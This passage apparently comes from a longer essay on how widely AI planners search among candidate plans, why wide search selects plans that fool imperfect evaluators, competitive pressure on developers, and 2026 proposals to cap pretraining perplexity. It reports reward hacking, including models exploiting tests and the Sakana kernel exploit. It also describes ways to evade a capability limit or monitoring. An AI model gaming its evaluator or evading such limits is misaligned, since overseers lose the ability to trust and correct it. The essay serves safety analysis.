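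Buyers can use lower prices to get better models, more candidates, longer reasoning or a smaller bill. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Much of the saving has thus gone into more computing per task. Longer reasoning often includes trying an approach, rejecting it and trying another, though this isn't the same as generating more independent candidates.

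Total computing capacity also limits how wide search can get. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the number of tasks given to agents grew just as fast, each task would get no more computing than before, and an agent could widen its search only by using models that need less computing or by using less computing for something else.

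## Under competition, would developers or planners keep search narrow?

Cheaper computing makes wide search affordable, but a developer or planner still has to choose it. In a system such as best-of-n, the developer sets the number of candidates, often considering what rivals are doing. A planner that decides how long to think makes the choice as it reasons, and it might keep its search narrow if it expects a wide one to mislead it.

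### Why rivals would widen the search

Gwern Branwen made the general form of the competitive argument in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents, which act on their own, would outcompete tools, which only make predictions or recommendations and leave the decisions to a person. Some people had hoped to keep AI safe by building only tools. But a company that uses an agent gets more done, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. Choosing actions also makes a system more capable, because it can learn which data to train on, which experiments to run, and how much computation to spend on a hard question. A developer who rules out these choices ends up with a worse product than a rival who allows them.

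The number of candidates to consider is one such choice. Suppose two developers have planners with the same proposal distribution and an exact checker, and customers go to whichever planner finds the better plan. If both planners draw five candidates, each wins half the time. If one draws 50 and the other still draws five, the first wins 91% of the time, because it drew 50 of the 55 candidates, and the second wins only 9%. Widening is therefore profitable whatever the rival does, provided the extra business is worth more than the extra computing. If both widen to 50, each again wins half the time, but both pay for ten times as many evaluations.

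An imperfect evaluator weakens this incentive but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the bell-curve model, if the evaluator's errors are independent and vary as much as the plans' true values do, the plan from the wider search is truly better about 75% of the time. If the errors have twice the spread of the true values, this falls to about 64%.

Proofs and well-tested code come closest to this picture, but wide search may spread beyond them. A company with a system for running 100 parallel attempts can use it for business plans by replacing the checker with a reward model. Anthropic already combined a checker and a reward model for some of its 2025 coding scores. Training could also spread wide search, since a model that earns rewards on math problems by trying many approaches may do the same on other tasks, where its own judgment is the only evaluator.

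The evidence that training spreads the habit of considering more candidates is indirect. Models that learned to exploit tests in one coding environment used different exploits elsewhere, so some habits carry over. But this finding concerns the kind of plan a model proposes, so it doesn't show that a model trained on checkable problems considers more candidates when it has no checker.

### Why a developer might stop

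A developer whose product gets worse can also lose customers to competitors. On one of the reasoning tests described earlier, choosing among 512 answers per question almost never gave a correct one, and no company would pay for that. Even harmless search can waste money when the evaluator can't pick out the better answers among the extra candidates.

A developer in this position can draw fewer candidates or improve the evaluator. A better evaluator makes a wider search worthwhile, so a developer who keeps improving the evaluator will probably end up searching more widely. The average quality of the chosen plans may rise even as the search becomes more likely to select a rare plan that badly fools the evaluator, unless the improvements happen to cover such plans.

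The search breadth that is best for the developer can also differ from what is best for everyone. Suppose that one proposal in a million badly fools the evaluator, that the planner always chooses such a plan when it draws one, and that the damage equals 1,000 standard deviations of ordinary plan value. If the evaluator's other errors vary as much as true values do, and computing is free, the best breadth for everyone is about 230 candidates, beyond which the added risk outweighs the gain from another candidate. If customers and bystanders bear nine tenths of the damage, the developer does best with about 1,900.

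These numbers depend entirely on the assumptions, but they show that a developer following its own incentive can stop well short of unlimited search and still consider far more than the three or five candidates in Turner's examples.

### When would the damage show?

A developer has a reason to cap search only if it notices the damage. Damage is easiest to notice when errors are common and someone can quickly compare the planner's choices with the truth. In the Sakana case, an outside user could inspect the kernels and find the exploit soon after the company announced its results. Rivals and unhappy customers have a strong reason to make such checks, so competition can help expose errors.

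Damage is harder to see when the developer's measure of success shares the evaluator's flaws. In the 100-step kernel search, a developer who watched only each kernel's speed would have seen steady progress and missed the growing gap between apparent and real gains. Similarly, if customers prefer confident advice and can't tell whether it is right, a reward model trained on their ratings will overrate confidence. Wider search will then produce more confident advice, and sales may rise even if the advice gets worse.

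Rare errors are hard to see even with a perfect measure. If a planner considers 230 candidates per decision and one proposal in a million fools the evaluator, a developer who tests 1,000 decisions has a 79% chance of seeing no fooling plan. A system that then makes a million decisions a day will choose about 230 such plans daily. The developer would probably hear about them eventually if each one did obvious harm. But if the plans concern a year of research or the design of a building, customers may act on many thousands before the first visibly fails.

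Anthropic's experience suggests that even careful developers miss flaws in their evaluators. The company trains models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with scoring rules. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's statement that flawed environments appear to have contributed to some recent incidents. A mistake in an evaluator used for training can change every later proposal. An incident gives the company a strong reason to fix the environment responsible, but only after the model has learned from it.

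### Would a planner hold itself back?

Developers might not need to limit search if planners limited it themselves. In an imagined dialogue with Nate Soares, Turner argued that an agent that cares about diamonds would decline to get smarter by considering more options if that meant deluding itself. The imagined Soares replied that the AI would still have to solve the alignment problem, now for its successors.

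Vivek Hebbar, who discussed the posts with Turner, described a model in which this restraint comes from ordinary planning. It works roughly as follows.

1. The agent aims at some ideal standard, and its evaluator estimates how well each plan would meet it.
2. The agent considers the plan "search widely and take the top score".
3. Its evaluator treats this like any other plan and predicts the consequences. Given how the evaluator works, some plans probably get very high scores without deserving them, and a wide search would find those plans.
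4. The wide search therefore gets a low score, and the agent doesn't run it.

In this model the agent would still want to improve its evaluator, because a better evaluator would help it meet the ideal standard. Turner doubted that people have such a standard behind their ordinary values. He thought the learned values themselves could steer an agent away from this kind of search. The agent would do the same thing under both accounts.

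Even a flawed evaluator could help a planner avoid risky kinds of search, because knowing that a kind of search is risky is much easier than recognizing the particular plan that would fool the evaluator. Similarly, someone who overspends when hungry can decide to eat before going to the supermarket, even if they could never tell in the store which purchases were mistakes.

The harder problem is knowing how much search is too much. In the example with 230 candidates, a planner that underestimates how common fooling plans are by a factor of ten would choose to search about 1,900 candidates, the same number as the developer who bears a tenth of the damage. A planner is likely to err in this direction because it can count the bad plans it caught but not the ones that fooled it, unless something later goes visibly wrong. It may also widen its search in small steps, with a real improvement at each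 step and no sign of trouble.

Another commenter on Turner's third post pointed out that the AI itself decides which plans count as attempts to fool it. If its idea of a diamond differs from its designers' idea, a plan they would call an exploit may look to the AI like a clever new way to make diamonds. Self-restraint can protect the AI from being wrong about what it wants, but gives it no reason to avoid Liemonds if it really wants them.

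Hebbar's argument applies only to planners that control their own search, and in many current systems the planner doesn't. A language model can't limit how many answers a best-of-n system requests from it, and Leela's network can't limit its search budget.

### Values that turn into targets

The comment about the schoolchild on a tropical island gives a reason to expect restraint to fade as an agent matures. The commenter agreed with Turner that most people, most of the time, act on learned influences triggered by familiar situations. But a capable agent can study these influences, work out what they are for, and adopt that purpose as an explicit goal.

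In the commenter's example, someone who dislikes spiders bets that they can spend a night in a haunted house. They have never done anything like this and don't picture the night in detail, so nothing triggers their dislike until they encounter a spider. Someone who had noticed the dislike and made "no spiders" an explicit rule would check the plan for spiders before accepting the bet. The commenter expected advanced agents to turn all their values into explicit rules and eventually combine them into a single goal that they pursue in every situation. That goal could be quite different from the original values, as when a kind person adopts a moral theory and does something extreme in its name.

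If this is right, an explicit goal lets the agent plan for situations where it has no habits, so its proposals can move away from familiar ones. The agent may also lose some protection if it maximizes the goal, because the goal is a summary of many learned reactions. Those reactions might have made it uneasy about a strange plan that the summary scores highly.

The person replying to this comment denied that an agent has a separate planner that could take over from its values. On this view, planning consists of the learned influences running repeatedly, with each thought serving as input to the next, much as a language model writes a long text one token at a time. An agent can learn to check for spiders, but the check has no effect unless something in the agent is still averse to them. The person also questioned why an agent would want to turn its values into a single goal. Someone who values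 time with their family would be unlikely to spend years working out an exact formula for that value before going home. And an AI that needs a successor could copy itself exactly, without writing down its values for a new kind of agent.

The commenter agreed that much of the disagreement is about how minds implement planning, and existing networks give some support to both sides. The Sokoban network fits the reply fairly well, because the same activations represent a proposed route and help score it. The full Leela engine instead has a separate search procedure that uses the network's outputs and can run for as long as the user chooses. AI systems can evidently plan either way, so the answer may depend on which works better.

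The haunted house example also partly supports restraint. An agent with the explicit rule "don't fool yourself" could apply it to a new search method for which it has no habits. So how dangerous explicit goals make an agent depends on whether it uses them to reject bad plans or to search for the plan that scores highest on a simplified version of what it values.

Training could lead planners to search more widely. The commenter expected training to strengthen whichever part of an agent gets results, even if that part is hard to aim safely. A planner that stops early out of caution will earn less reward on math problems than one that keeps searching, so training on those problems will gradually remove its caution. Training could also teach caution by including tasks where a wide search leads to plans that look good but fail, but developers can build such tasks only for failures they know how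 to detect.

### Would an agreed limit touch search?

If each developer widens search because its rivals might, an agreement could leave them all better off. In late 2026, two leading AI companies publicly discussed a common limit on AI. OpenAI's chief scientist started the exchange with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity here measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

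OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed about a week later. It credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, but also calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argued cautious companies would be left behind without shared rules. The company said that pausing work on its most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost". It did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

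Companies sometimes accept competitive disadvantages voluntarily. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This counts against the idea that competition always prevents restraint, although neither measure limits how many candidates a finished model considers.

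Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), soon answered OpenAI's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, and a lower loss means better prediction.

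| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit on loss alone could lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might carry a greater risk of AI behaving in ways people didn't intend.

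Such a limit would not restrict search directly, because a model has the same pretraining loss whether it answers once or a developer picks the best of 1,000 answers. In the table, o1 and o3 may be examples of this, since they write out much longer reasoning than GPT-4o before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from the scores how much came from better proposals and how much from trying more approaches within the reasoning.

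The indirect effects probably favor wider search. A developer who can't improve a model through pretraining will look for gains elsewhere, and extra candidates are one of the easiest places to find them. If training and search traded off as they did in Hex, a developer would need about 15 times as much search to make up for forgoing a tenfold increase in training. (That figure is only suggestive, because the agents in Hex learned entirely from self-play, which a limit on pretraining loss wouldn't restrict.)

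The limit would also apply to the stage of training that makes proposals human-like. Let P be the distribution of the text used for the measurement, most of it written by people, and Q the model's predictions. The average loss is

$$L = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where H(P) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. For a given text, a lower loss therefore means that the model's distribution is closer to the human one. A floor on L would stop developers from bringing pretrained models any closer to human text, while leaving them free to move the models as far from it as they liked through reinforcement learning. Predicting text better also makes a model more capable in general, so this doesn't make the limit a bad idea. But it does nothing to preserve human-like proposals, and heavier reinforcement learning could make them less so.

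Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence of how much progress would continue under such a limit. It covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula predicted each model's capability score from its release date and its perplexity before reasoning training. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

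Ivanov inferred that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models. Developers under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning and search, so progress could be faster than the 52% figure implies. Progress could also be slower, because open models often learn from the answers of stronger models, and the limit would slow those stronger models too.

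OpenAI's history supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit on pretraining loss set just below GPT-4's would have allowed most of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit today would restrict more than it would have in 2023.

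Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported the limit despite finding several weaknesses. A company could evade it with a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods and use them all at once when the limit was lifted. Current pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Larsen and colleagues still thought that a flawed limit would gain time and could be improved.

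Kaplan proposed tracking three more things: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score could reflect search, but only if testers gave the model as many attempts as its users would. A model that stays below a safety threshold with one attempt might exceed it with 1,000.

A limit on search would be harder to enforce than a limit on training. Training a leading model takes months in a large computing center, and auditors can inspect the records. Anyone with access to the model can widen the search by asking the same question 1,000 times and ranking the answers with another model. The developer could look for repeated questions, but a customer can reword them, and nobody can monitor a model that runs on the customer's own computers.
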